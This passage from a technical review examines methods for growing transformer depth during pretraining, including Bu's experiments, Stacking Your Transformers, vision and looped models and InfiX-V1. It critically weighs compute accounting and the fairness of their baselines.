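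Bu also trained a full-depth model for 120,000 steps with its own complete learning rate schedule, and this model finished well behind the grown one. This is a much better test than measuring a longer baseline run partway through, but it leaves out the compute used to train the small model before growth. Counting that compute would give the baseline about 130,000 steps for the 7-billion-parameter model, but about 271,000 for the 124-million-parameter model, so at the smaller size a 120,000-step run is far too short for an equal-compute comparison.

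The large test also used little data for the size of its model. At the stated batch size, the run processed about 39 billion tokens, fewer than six per parameter, while *Stacking Your Transformers* cites a recommendation of about 20. An ordinary model with fewer layers might have made better use of that compute, so part of the fivefold speedup may come from choosing a baseline too large for its data.

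Bu's fitted scaling curves are not affected by the shortage of data. They cover dense models of 0.25 to 2 billion parameters, trained with 50 tokens per parameter, and mixture-of-experts models of 0.2 to 0.5 billion active parameters, trained with 100 tokens per parameter. At equal loss, growth was three to five times as efficient as the baselines, and its advantage increased with scale. But the baselines used a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, not the best model size for each compute budget.

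Bu's success with a one-layer start seems to contradict the failure of one in *Stacking Your Transformers*, but the two studies used small models differently. In the earlier study, which used a cosine schedule, the small model trained briefly and mainly supplied weights to copy. Bu trained the small model for most of the run, and the larger model that followed then trained for a long period at a high learning rate. Bu also used a version of Muon, an optimiser whose best learning rate changed little with model size, while many growth studies used AdamW.

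### Preserving the function without blocking learning

Bu argues that preserving the model's outputs does not guarantee fast learning afterwards, because new layers that start entirely at zero cannot train. The main comparison therefore favours random or copied layers, even though adding them makes the loss jump.

The paper's appendix qualifies this. Copying a layer and setting only its last matrix to zero also preserves the outputs exactly. In Bu's tests, such layers learned as fast as ordinary copies and avoided the jump in loss. Setting the normalisation weights to zero, as Shen and colleagues had done, made the new layers learn slowly. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, layers with zero outputs were also almost as efficient as plain copies (46.6% compared with 49.1%).

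In Gong and colleagues' slow controls from 2019, the new layers also started with zero outputs, but their other weights were random instead of copied, which may explain the difference. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) attributes both steadier learning and better performance to function preservation. The comparisons above support steadier learning but don't clearly show better final performance.

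### Hybrid, vision and looped models

Depth growth can also work on architectures other than the standard transformer. *Stacking Your Transformers* tests it on Samba, which alternates attention with Mamba layers. Mamba layers carry a running summary of the text. Growing a model from 4 layers to 12 saved 37% to 38% of the compute at equal loss, counting the compute used to train the small model. The researchers copied the layers in groups to preserve the alternating pattern, so they tripled the depth instead of quadrupling it.

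*Growing to See* (2026) applies gradual growth to vision transformers that learn from images without labels. The model starts with B layers and adds B more at each stage until it has K times as many. Stage i has a length proportional to i^α, so if growth spans the whole run, the relative compute is

(1^(α+1) + 2^(α+1) + … + K^(α+1)) / (K × (1^α + 2^α + … + K^α))

With six stages, this is 72% for α = 1 and 81% for α = 2. The method keeps the number of steps and the batch size the same, so the comparison is at equal steps. It also continues the overall learning rate schedule through each switch instead of restarting it.

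*UpLoop* uses growth to prepare looped transformers, building on the resemblance between grown and looped models that Saunshi and colleagues noticed. The model grows from a quarter of its final depth to half and then to full depth. The paper's title describes the method as needing no extra pretraining compute, which is closer to an equal-FLOP standard than an equal-step one. If the three stages were equally long, the run would use 58% of the layer compute of full-depth training, and the saving could offset the repeated passes that looping requires.

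### Growth in full-size language models

Large models built by growth provide little direct evidence of savings. FLM-101B, a 101-billion-parameter model from 2023, used MSG's growth method but, as *Stacking Your Transformers* points out, has no baseline trained from scratch. SOLAR and LLaMA Pro added layers to fully trained models and then continued training them, so they do not test whether growth is worthwhile when starting from scratch.

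*InfiX-V1* (2026) is the most ambitious example. The final model has 209 billion parameters, of which it uses 14 billion for each token, and it trained on 13.4 trillion tokens. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it could grow by adding layers, adding experts or using more of its existing experts for each token. It grew in four steps:

- It used more of its existing experts for each token.
- It gained layers by stacking.
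- It gained new experts, copied from the busiest ones with some added noise.
- It again used more experts for each token.

The learning rate warmed up again over 100 steps after the second and third changes. The loss rose sharply when the model gained layers but fell below its previous level before the warm-up ended. The loss took much longer to recover after experts were copied, which suggests that new experts need to be added early enough to leave plenty of training time.

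The report's 20% saving in compute at equal loss comes from two pairs of small models, which grew from 12 layers to 18 and from 16 to 24. The largest had 3 billion parameters and used 0.43 billion per token. This result is more reliable than the 35% from *Stacking Your Transformers* because the runs had decayed learning rates and the total included compute spent before growth. Applying it to the full-size model, which has 209 billion parameters, is still a large extrapolation.

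In a test at an intermediate size, the researchers grew a 16-billion-parameter model from 27 layers to 43. At equal FLOPs, its average score was 4.8 points higher than that of a control kept at 27 layers. Adding experts and using more of them raised the score by only 0.7 points. The result shows that adding depth was the better use of further compute, but not that growing the model was better than training all 43 layers from the start.

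The claim that InfiX-V1 has eight times the "intelligence per compute" of its nearest rival is weaker still. The measure is (1 − S)^(−1/α) / C, where S is the average test score as a fraction, C is the training compute and α is a constant fitted to other models. The exponent can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in the result. If α were 0.1, InfiX-V1's 1.3-point lead over DeepSeek-V4-Flash would give it a 1.9-fold advantage before dividing by compute. The models also differ in data and design, so the measure cannot isolate the effect of growth.

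InfiX-V1's training data included more specialised knowledge when experts were added, and harder mathematics and code when layers were added. Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling, which *Growing Transformers* (2025) lists among the methods for growing depth, also combines adding layers with a planned order of training data. Such combinations may work well, but measuring how much growth contributes would require a full-depth baseline with the same total compute and the same changes in data.
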